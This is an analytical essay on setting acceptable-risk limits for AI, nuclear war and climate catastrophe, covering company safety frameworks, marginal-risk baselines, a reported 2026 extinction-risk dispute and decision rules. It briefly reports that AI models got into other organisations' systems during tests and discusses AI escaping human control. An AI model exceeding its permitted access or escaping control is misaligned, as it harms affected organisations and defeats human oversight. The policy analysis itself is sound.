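Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills a million people. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces how the AI model's abilities could lead to such an attack. If 20 groups attempt one each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, the yearly risk without the model is 1 in 5,000. Raising each group's chance by 50% would add the maximum 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold is therefore the level of biological skill at which a model raises an attacker's chance of success by 50%.

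The same risk model can be used to work out which safeguards would be enough. If filters stopped nine out of ten groups from getting useful help, the AI could make the remaining groups six times as likely to succeed before the added risk reached the limit.

Once the capability threshold is set, testers only have to check whether each new model can give the dangerous instructions, which is much easier than estimating the probability of an attack. But the threshold itself still depends on uncertain estimates, such as the number of groups that would attempt one. If 200 groups were trying instead of the 20 assumed, the same threshold would permit ten times the intended risk, and no test of the model would reveal the error. The test results are also uncertain because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a system's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

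Regulators also use a cruder measure, the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Koessler and colleagues would use such compute thresholds only as a first filter, because a large model may be harmless and computing power is an even less reliable indicator of danger than capabilities are.

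The original limit must specify which scenarios and what period it covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which left the total nearly unchanged. If an AI company applied one limit separately to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it would allow about three times as much risk as a company that applied the same limit to the total. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months would suit the business cycle, but a terrorist group might need several years to turn a model's advice into a weapon, and a one-year limit would miss that attack.

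### Who makes the estimate?

A company that has just spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to judge the model's risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think setting a risk limit in advance would make it harder for companies to do this. It would also give companies a reason to act on risk estimates, which they could otherwise commission and ignore. Since the limit applies to harm and not to the means of preventing it, companies could find cheaper or better safeguards as the technology changes.

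But a company that may release a model only when the estimated added risk is below 1 in 10,000 has an incentive to produce an estimate below that number. The inputs are so uncertain that it often could, and the result would look more rigorous than a plain statement that the model seems safe. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors to judge each step of an attack, from the idea to the release of the agent, so that no one person determines the total. Using separate assessors limits the effect of one person's bias but doesn't correct a bias they all share. If five assessors each give half the correct probability for their step and the company multiplies the results, the total is too low by a factor of 32.

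Neither side has all the information needed for an honest estimate. In the example, the company knows best how much its model would help an attacker, but intelligence agencies are more likely to know whether 20 groups or 200 are trying to attack. A company working alone would have to guess that number, which is one of the most important inputs.

Some critics object that AI, like electricity, has countless uses that no supplier could foresee or should answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem whenever they decide who is responsible for an injury. A regulator could limit the threshold to harms that come directly from developing, deploying or using a model, including misuse by criminals, and leave out indirect effects such as unemployment. This limit works for a biological attack but is harder to apply to a slow collapse in which AI weakens many institutions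 at once, because almost every step would count as indirect.

Given these problems, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them. A company that crossed one might have to carry out more tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. They want companies to start experimenting with such thresholds, but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define them.

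### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The word "intolerable" resembles the language of British nuclear regulation, but a company could keep this promise without stating a probability, because the commitments let each company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

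The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to define measurable tiers of risk for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They define the tiers by a model's capabilities and may add estimates of risk. They must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company chooses the level of risk it will accept. A signatory that would accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and one that would accept 1 in a million could both comply if each explained its reasoning and followed it.

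California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. That gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to a maximum probability of catastrophe.

The companies' own documents mix precise and imprecise terms. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gave no maximum probability for it. xAI's August 2025 framework did contain numbers. One of its release criteria was that a model should lie less than half the time on a particular honesty test. That criterion is measurable, but it may still be arbitrary, because xAI had published no calculation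 connecting it to the chance of a disaster.

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a maximum acceptable risk, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A company that combined the best features of all 12 frameworks would score 54% overall. It would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas, so companies have little good practice on limits to copy from each other.

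The scores rate companies' written frameworks, not their behaviour, so a company might be more or less careful than its framework suggests. They also depend on a standard that some of the same researchers helped write. That objection applies less to the finding about limits, because anyone can check whether the frameworks set a maximum probability for a specified harm. SaferAI's researchers add that a company without an explicit limit still has one implied by the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders can't easily see that limit or notice when the company relaxes it.

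### Marginal risk

Several of the 12 companies measure a model's danger relative to what competitors have already released. This makes some sense for dangers that existed before AI. Terrorists could try to make biological weapons without any model, so it would be odd to blame a company for all of that risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to limit marginal risk for such dangers, provided that companies state the increase as an absolute amount. A percentage alone doesn't show how large the increase is, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

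A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI, with the company's earlier models, or with its competitors' models too. Suppose two companies each plan to release a model that would give terrorists the same help, and that either release would create a 5% chance of catastrophe. Each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds no risk, because the other will release one anyway. Both models would pass a limit on marginal risk, and the world would face the full 5% chance of catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

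A baseline that moves with the market can also let the permitted risk grow over time. If every new model may be 10% riskier than the best one already available, the permitted risk grows nearly sevenfold in 20 releases. Ziosi and colleagues' warning about shifting baselines applies here, since no single increase would look alarming. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

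Marginal risk is least suited to assessing loss of human control over AI, the case that matters most for extinction. The baseline risk is zero until someone builds an AI that could escape control, so the first such system adds all of the risk. A company could avoid this conclusion only by counting a rival's future system in the baseline.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views within a week. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. In a post reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

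Other specialists have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

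Hubinger specifies both the harm and the period, so his figure is unusually easy to compare with a limit. The table uses 10%, the bottom of his range.

| Limit | Risk it allows over ten years | How many times higher 10% is |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's upper line for 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Compton's limit, for a single event | 3 in a million | 33,000 |
| Russell's looser limit | 1 in 10 million | 1 million |
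| Russell's stricter limit | 1 in 100 million | 10 million |
| Kent's limit, counting only present lives | 1 in 100 trillion | 10 trillion |

If Hubinger's estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would still be above every limit in the table. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years amounts to 82 million expected deaths a year, more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes.

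His figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation. Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. This makes the figure weaker as an estimate, but such uncertainty doesn't help a company that has to show its product is safe.

Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as a way to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Coxon is harder to dismiss on those grounds because he left two months before he would have received his own shares, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees at AI companies were generally more worried. That could be because better-informed people worry more, or because companies founded by worried people promote those who share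 their views.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’ Within*, reports that Hubinger also considered the risk from current models low. If nearly all the danger lies in systems that don't exist yet, the company could meet a strict yearly limit today and exceed it a thousandfold a few years later. A regulator would have to apply the limit before a company trained the dangerous system, when there would be no model to test.

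The Trump administration did not accept the case for slowing down. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", Constantin reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts that President Trump promised on 29 September not to "stifle" AI. Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing development. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Securities law gives companies reason to list every danger they can think of, so the warning is not evidence of how probable those risks are. Investors would still learn of a risk that Anthropic had never publicly called acceptable or unacceptable.

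### Does the White House accord set a limit?

Later on 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should do the same, and an independent board committee should oversee both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

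None of these layers sets an acceptable level of risk. An auditor could confirm that every control worked as the company intended without establishing whether the remaining chance of catastrophe was 1 in a million or 1 in 10. Financial auditors can judge a company's accounts because accounting rules define what the accounts should show, while under the accord each AI company sets the goals for its own controls and the auditor judges only whether the controls meet them.

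The accord does address a real weakness. In SaferAI's scoring, seven of the 12 companies got no marks for internal audit, and the median score for governance was 20%. Outside auditors and board committees might catch the kind of failure that several signatories had just reported, in which models got into other organisations' systems during tests. They would also be needed to enforce a limit if anyone set one. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord mentions that the measures might later become law, so the accord could still lead to a limit.

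For now the agreement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, asks who could make a company stop if an auditor found a dangerous capability, and who would decide whether a risk was "acceptable". For a nuclear operator, the answer to both questions is ONR, which can withhold its licence. Under the agreement, the company that profits from releasing a model makes the final decision on it.

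Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same phrase (IANS, *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence*, 2026). By early December, Amodei had published five proposals for legislation in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*, 2026). Critics of self-regulation have also organised a campaign called Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

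### Would benefits or rivalry justify the risk?

Someone can accept Hubinger's figure and still think companies should continue, for instance because the benefits are so large. In Charles Jones's model, a planner with a relative risk aversion of 2 would reject a 10% risk of extinction in return for faster growth alone but accept it if AI also halved the death rate. Safety limits for other industries already reflect their benefits, but Koessler and colleagues doubt that any other industry's benefits are comparable to AI's, and they see no easy way to measure AI's benefits. Shipping regulators have used company revenues to estimate what a risk is worth, but a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than to the company that made it.

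The benefits of advanced AI are a weaker argument against delaying it than against giving it up altogether. Suppose it would halve the number of deaths in the world, from about 60 million a year to 30 million. Each year of delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, which equals the expected deaths from a 0.37% chance of extinction in a population of 8.2 billion. A one-year delay would therefore save lives on balance if it reduced a 10% risk of extinction to less than about 9.6%, even without counting future generations. Whether a delay would reduce the risk that much is harder to judge. It might if safety researchers used the time to find the plan that Hubinger says is missing, but it would achieve little if they could learn what they need only by studying more capable models.

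The other reason to continue is the need to stay ahead of China, which Trump has cited when rejecting calls for a slowdown, according to Steinbock. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones didn't, the world might face the same danger from developers who took less care. A lead can also give defenders time. In December 2026, after American agencies and companies urged everyone to replace vulnerable encryption quickly, Mowshowitz warned that new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies lacked a large lead.

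How far this argument goes depends on three quantities. Let $r_1$ be the risk of catastrophe if American companies build superintelligence first, $r_2$ the risk if Chinese companies do, and $q$ the chance that China would go ahead if the United States stopped. Continuing lowers the total risk only if

$$r_1 < q\,r_2$$

If the risk is 10% from an American system and 15% from a Chinese one, China would have to be more than two-thirds likely to continue alone for the argument to hold. This calculation favors the argument by assuming that an American success would remove the danger from a later Chinese system. It also counts only catastrophe, so someone who feared Chinese dominance almost as much as extinction would accept a higher $r_1$ to avoid it.

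The people most opposed to continuing think it matters little who wins. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. The two risks are then nearly equal, and the inequality can hold only if China is almost certain to go ahead. On this view the choice of threshold makes little difference, since every limit ever proposed would forbid the project. People who think American companies are much more careful than Chinese ones, or that a first system could be safe enough to guard against later ones, will reach a different conclusion using the same formula.

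Governments can also change $q$. Each side continues largely because it believes the other will, so a treaty that both could verify would weaken the argument for continuing on both sides. Smith argues that China's leaders need to become properly scared of AI, which would have a similar effect. Under a treaty, however, countries would give up some of the benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. The treaty would also have to specify which systems are too dangerous to build. Two governments that distrust each other are unlikely to agree on an estimate of the probability of extinction, so negotiators would probably define these systems by their computing power and capabilities, which inspectors can check.

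## Should one threshold govern all three risks, or any?

A treaty on AI would probably limit computing power, the Paris Agreement limits temperature, and the Pentagon's safety rules limit accidental detonations. To compare how much danger each allows, we would have to convert them all into probabilities of the same harm. A simple argument for then holding all three risks to one number is that a collapse is just as bad for the people who live through it whether missiles, failed harvests or an AI caused it. But limits on industrial risks also depend on who benefits, who is exposed and what people would give up by refusing the risk, and the three risks differ in all these ways.

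### How the three risks differ

Nine governments impose the risk of nuclear war on everyone else. Their citizens and allies get most of the protection that nuclear weapons provide, while many of the people who would starve in a nuclear winter live in countries without it. The risk recurs every year, but a state that gave up its weapons would stop adding to it.

Billions of people contribute to climate change, though very unequally. Much of the benefit from past emissions went to people in rich countries who have since died, and the carbon dioxide they released will keep the planet warmer for centuries. No country could escape the risk by cutting its own emissions to zero.

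With advanced AI, a handful of companies create the risk, and most of the benefits are still to come. Much of the danger may come during a single transition, when AI first becomes able to escape human control. Governments could refuse the risk before then by stopping a few projects, but perhaps nobody could afterwards. Of the three risks, AI is therefore the most like a reactor that is still waiting for its licence.

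In *Calling the Odds on Doomsday*, the environmental campaigner Jonathon Porritt (2026) asks when each of the three disasters would become irreversible. For nuclear war, that point is the launch, minutes before the damage. For the Atlantic circulation, it may come decades before the current stops. For AI, it could be the release of one system, and people might not notice that they had passed it. This affects how much risk to tolerate, because a government that accepts a small risk of war this year can usually reconsider next year, but it may get only one decision about superintelligence.

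The table caps the chance of collapse from each risk separately at 1 in 1,000 per century. It assumes that a nuclear war and 4°C of warming would each have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a collapse.

| Risk | When the danger falls | What the cap requires | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Every year while the weapons exist | A chance of war below about 1 in 10,000 a year | Nine governments |
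| Climate change | Gradually, from all past and future emissions | A chance of 4°C below 1%, if less warming is harmless | Nearly every country |
| AI | Perhaps within one decade | A chance of collapse below 1 in 1,000 for the whole transition | A few companies and their governments |

The cap would require a hundredfold cut in the risk of nuclear war if Martin Hellman's estimate of 1% a year is right, and the same cut in the risk from AI if Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% is right. But the nuclear states would have to keep the risk down for a hundred years, whereas AI developers would have to reduce it before they built the dangerous system.

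Restating the per-century cap as 1 in 100,000 a year would change almost nothing for nuclear war. For a ten-year AI transition, it would allow a total risk of only 1 in 10,000, a tenth of what the per-century cap allows. But under the per-century cap, AI developers could use up the whole allowance in a decade and leave none for the next generation's inventions.

These differences could justify different limits. One reason to be stricter about nuclear war and climate change is that they threaten many people who get little benefit from the weapons or the fuel. But there is also a reason to be stricter about AI, since a machine that hasn't been built is much easier to refuse than either of those risks. The total risk allowed by the separate limits also has to be tolerable.

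### A shared budget

A thousand activities that each carry a 1 in a million risk of collapse every year together create a risk of

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000} \text{ a year}$$

or about 9.5% a century. As with nuclear plants, a limit on each activity controls the total only if someone also limits their number.

Shulman and Thornley take a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI this century, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, and treat the risks as independent. The chance of escaping all three is then $0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95$, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Even if the world abolished nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, the remaining 10% risk from AI would be ten times a 1% limit on the total.

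A shared budget would set the total acceptable risk first and then divide it among the three threats. Suppose governments cap the combined risk of collapse from climate change, nuclear war and AI at 1.2% this century. The starting risks and costs in the table are invented, and each halving of a given risk costs the same as the last.

| Risk | Starting risk | Cost of each halving | Limit with equal shares | Cost | Limit at lowest total cost | Cost |
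|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.6% | $4 trillion | 0.4% | $8 trillion | 0.8% | $4 trillion |
| Nuclear war | 1.6% | $1 trillion | 0.4% | $2 trillion | 0.2% | $3 trillion |
| AI | 6.4% | $1 trillion | 0.4% | $4 trillion | 0.2% | $5 trillion |
| Total | 9.6% | | 1.2% | $14 trillion | 1.2% | $12 trillion |

Both divisions leave the same total risk, but equal shares cost $2 trillion more. At the cheaper division, another trillion dollars would remove about the same amount of risk whichever risk governments spent it on, so moving money from one risk to another cannot lower the total. With costs like these, each risk's share of the risk budget is proportional to the cost of halving it. The starting risks don't affect the shares, as long as each risk starts above its limit.

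An efficient policy would set one limit on the total risk and different limits on each danger, with the strictest limits on the dangers that are cheapest to reduce. But this would give every industry a reason to exaggerate the cost of reducing its risk. It may also be unfair, because people who gain nothing from fossil fuels would have to live with the looser climate limit. A prudent policy would also reserve part of the total for hazards nobody has thought of yet.

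No institution has the power to run such a budget. Governments have never agreed on how to divide even the carbon budget among countries, which is easier because they can measure emissions.

### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

The invented example measures cost in dollars and assumes a dollar is always worth the same. That assumption fails when prevention takes a large part of a society's income. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that it may then be wrong to prevent every disaster whose prevention passes a cost-benefit test.

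In their simplest example, two disasters will certainly happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both now and at that date. With a relative risk aversion of 2, welfare at each date is $-1/C$, where $C$ is consumption.

| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
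| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project costs 35% of consumption and is worthwhile on its own, because society would give up as much as 40% to prevent either disaster while the other was still coming. But it would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. Paying for one project leaves society poorer, so another sacrifice hurts more. It also gives society a richer future, so preventing the remaining disaster is less urgent. Society would then give up only 33% of its remaining consumption for the second project, which is less than the 35% it costs.

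Martin and Pindyck summarise their general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". If $w_i$ is the largest share of consumption that society would give up to prevent disaster $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the share that prevention actually takes, then with a risk aversion of 2 society should choose the set of disasters that maximises

$$\frac{1 + \sum B_i}{\prod (1 + K_i)}, \qquad B_i = \frac{w_i}{1 - w_i}, \qquad K_i = \frac{\tau_i}{1 - \tau_i}$$

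A government that deals with the worst danger first and then considers the others can miss the best combination. In one example, society would pay up to half its consumption to prevent a large disaster, and preventing it would cost a third. Society would pay up to three-eighths to prevent either of two smaller disasters, and preventing each would cost a fifth. Doing nothing scores 1, preventing only the large disaster scores 1.33 and preventing all three scores 1.37. Preventing only the two smaller ones scores highest, at 1.41.

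Martin and Pindyck also tried the rule on rough estimates for seven hazards: a deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing each hazard was worth the cost when considered alone. But under the rule, society should not prevent climate catastrophe or earthquakes if its risk aversion is 2. If its risk aversion is 4, it should prevent climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The result for climate catastrophe changes because it is rare but severe, and greater risk aversion gives severe losses more weight. Martin and Pindyck call their inputs speculative, so these results are not recommendations. But setting three thresholds from separate cost-benefit studies could clearly produce a poor policy.

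The result does not hold at a risk aversion of 1, where the ordinary test works and society should prevent every disaster that passes it. It also matters little for cheap precautions. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost the United States about 0.14% of GDP a year, so it would be worth funding even if its benefits were considerably smaller.

Martin and Pindyck's model also assumes that society continues, poorer, after each disaster. Extinction risks have the opposite effect, in that removing one makes removing the next more valuable, because humanity is then less likely to be killed by another threat. Suppose two threats each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, leaving a 25% chance that humanity survives both. Removing one raises the chance of survival to 50%, a gain of 25 points, and removing the other then adds 50 points. When the threats are 1% each, the difference is negligible.

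### When one risk changes another

Preventing one disaster can also make another more or less likely. Martin and Pindyck note that measures against nuclear terrorism may also stop some bioterrorism, so they treat the two as a single hazard with a single price.

AI is harder to combine with the other risks because it could raise or lower them. It might speed up work on clean energy or help officers recognise a false missile warning. But it might also help a navy find the submarines that guarantee retaliation. Shulman and Thornley raise the possibility that most nuclear risk comes from future technologies that make a country doubt its weapons would survive a first strike, which would give both sides a reason to strike first.

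A limit on AI alone would not account for these effects. Suppose the limit is the 0.2% share from the example above. A system with a 0.3% chance of causing a collapse itself would exceed the limit, even if it lowered the risk from nuclear war by 0.5 percentage points and so reduced the total risk. A system with a 0.1% chance of causing a collapse would stay within it, even if it also raised the nuclear risk by 0.5 points and so added 0.6 points to the total.

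Regulators could instead limit the net change in total risk, but developers would then have a reason to claim credit because their systems might prevent wars and famines. A cautious regulator could count harmful side effects once they were plausible and helpful ones only after someone had demonstrated them. That would sometimes block a system that would have made the world safer.

### Rules without a fixed limit

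A decision-maker who maximises expected value needs no threshold. For each option, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the option with the highest total. This uses all the information available and avoids treating a 0.99% risk as acceptable but a 1.01% risk as forbidden. Gowers uses this reasoning to explain why mathematicians might work on AI safety. If they could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, so the work is worth doing whatever level of risk is acceptable.

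The usual defence of the rule is that, over many gambles, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, replies that this depends on the gambles faced. Suppose a civilisation can repeatedly take a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the value of its future and a 40% chance of ending it. Each bet raises expected value by 20%, so the rule requires the civilisation to keep betting, even though its chance of surviving ten bets is 0.6%.

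The rule can also let a tiny probability of a huge outcome outweigh every other consideration. In a story that Kosonen takes from Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises him a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal is almost sure that the stranger is lying, but as long as he gives the promise some chance of being true, the stranger can increase the promised reward until paying looks worthwhile. A government that counted 10¹⁷ future lives would be vulnerable to similar demands from anyone who claimed that enough of those lives were at risk.

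Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory of how to weigh such prospects has at least one of three problems. It may be reckless, and risk any gain, however great, for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. It may be timid, and give up any gain, however great, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. A fixed threshold is timid about risks close to it. A 1% threshold, for example, would reject a cure for every disease if the cure raised a project's risk from 0.999% to 1.001%.

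Bostrom's rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is attractive if nearly all the value at stake depends on humanity keeping its long-term prospects, because policymakers then don't need to compare one good future with another. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that the value of the future is not all-or-nothing. They imagine a world government that would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control. If a free future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the present system has an expected value of 99 and the world government 95, but under Maxipok the world government is still the better choice because it eliminates the risk of extinction.

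In that example the world government is worth having only if the risk without it is above 5%. With a threshold of 2%, people could give weight to freedom and reject the government at a risk of 1%, whereas under Maxipok they would have to keep reducing the risk, however small it became.

Another approach is to spend money wherever it removes the most risk per dollar. Kosonen estimates, mostly from earlier research, how much $10,000 would reduce the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster over the next century. The reduction is 1 in 10 billion for AI safety, 1 in 50 trillion for preventing pandemics and 1 in 33,000 trillion for finding asteroids. On these figures, AI safety is 5,000 times as effective as pandemic prevention. A threshold doesn't measure how much risk each dollar removes, so applying one might mean spending money on a risk that is above the limit but almost impossible to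 reduce.

However, the ranking depends heavily on guesses. The AI figure assumes a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and that $1 billion would reduce that chance by a hundredth. Counting only people alive now, $10,000 would then save 0.8 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 if it were spent on bed nets against malaria. If the chance of extinction were 10%, it would save about 80. The rule also only divides a budget that somebody else has set, and a company can't use it to decide when to abandon a project.

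A government could also keep the ALARP duty and drop the upper limit, so nobody would have to estimate the total probability of collapse. This would work well for measures such as moving missile submarines further from an enemy's coast. But regulators usually use ALARP to make an activity safer without asking whether it should go ahead. If the best available safeguards still left a 10% chance of extinction, a developer who had installed them all could claim to have complied. The regulator could prevent this by treating "don't build it" as a precaution, but it would then face the cost-benefit problem again, because it would have to weigh everything society would lose by refusing.

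### Precaution

Under precautionary principles, people should act against a serious danger before they have proof or reliable probabilities. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) traces a version for catastrophes to the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who based it on the work of John Rawls. In this version, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they could not accept.

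Its great strength is that it can guide action where estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. It fits climate change fairly well, since most people could live with a slower-growing but stable world. It fits AI if the main benefit is more wealth for people who are already rich, but less well if AI would save people dying of cancer, because they care a great deal about what they could gain.

Nuclear deterrence shows the main weakness of strong precautionary principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that they are paralysing, because they forbid every option when each carries some risk of disaster. Keeping nuclear weapons could end in nuclear war, and giving them up could lead to a world war or to conquest by a state that kept its own. Aiming to avoid the worst outcome doesn't settle the choice unless people can say which of these outcomes is worst or weigh how likely each is.

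Precaution also needs a threshold. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that people should not take costly measures against every imaginable catastrophe, so a scenario must reach a minimum level of plausibility. Gardiner restricts his precautionary principle to "realistic outcomes", a condition others call an "anti-paranoia requirement". Someone still has to decide how plausible an outcome must be to count as realistic.

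### May very small probabilities be ignored?

Several writers have proposed a *de minimis* threshold, a probability so small that people may treat it as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which sensible people usually ignore. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. With such a threshold, Pascal could dismiss the mugger's tiny chance of delivering a vast reward and keep his money.

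*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) distinguishes ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may accept a large risk of side effects because a medicine works, but only after considering that risk. A cut-off removes any risk below it from consideration. Britain's lower threshold for industrial risks doesn't do this, because operators must still take reasonable precautions against risks that fall below it.

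Their main objection is that the result depends on how people group the risk. Suppose a chemical gives everyone on Earth a 1 in a million chance of dying. In a village of 1,000 people, the chance that it kills anyone is about 1 in 1,000, so a council with a cut-off of 1 in 500 ignores it. If all 8.2 million such villages reason the same way, about 8,200 people die. The decision therefore has to cover everyone exposed, but it would also have to cover later generations and the other chemicals that regulators will approve, and nobody can predict all of that. The cut-off was supposed to save officials trouble, but applying it properly would require more analysis than they can do.

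Kosonen describes a similar problem with how outcomes are divided. An asteroid is extremely unlikely to end humanity in any particular hour, such as between one and two o'clock on a given afternoon in 2055. Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk for the century, spread evenly over its 876,600 hours, is about 1 in 5 million per hour. That is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs, so anyone who counted each hour as a separate outcome would ignore the entire risk. Dividing the century into microseconds would put each outcome below Monton's cut-off too.

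One repair is to rank possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends, so that outcomes in the middle count however finely someone divides them. Kosonen finds this more plausible, and extinction would usually still count, because there is a fair chance of futures both better and worse than it. But people who follow the rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, would ignore outcomes only if they would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) also criticise this version in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*

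Cut-offs can also lead to choices that are plainly wrong. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine two playground paints that differ only in that one has a minute chance of causing cancer. Under a rule that ignores this chance, the paints are equally good, even though the safer one costs no more.

*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about Kosonen's research, describes many defence systems that could each try to stop an approaching asteroid. If a million systems each had a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be better than 99%. But if every operator used Condorcet's cut-off, each would ignore its system's chance of success and save the small cost of trying, and the asteroid would hit.

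The usual estimates of the total risk from climate change, nuclear war and AI are all too large to ignore. But people could still neglect these risks if they applied a cut-off to each contributing decision separately. A coal plant that emits 160 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over its life warms the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, so its owner could dismiss the chance that it tips the climate into catastrophe, and the owners of thousands of other plants could reason the same way about theirs.

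### What a stated limit adds

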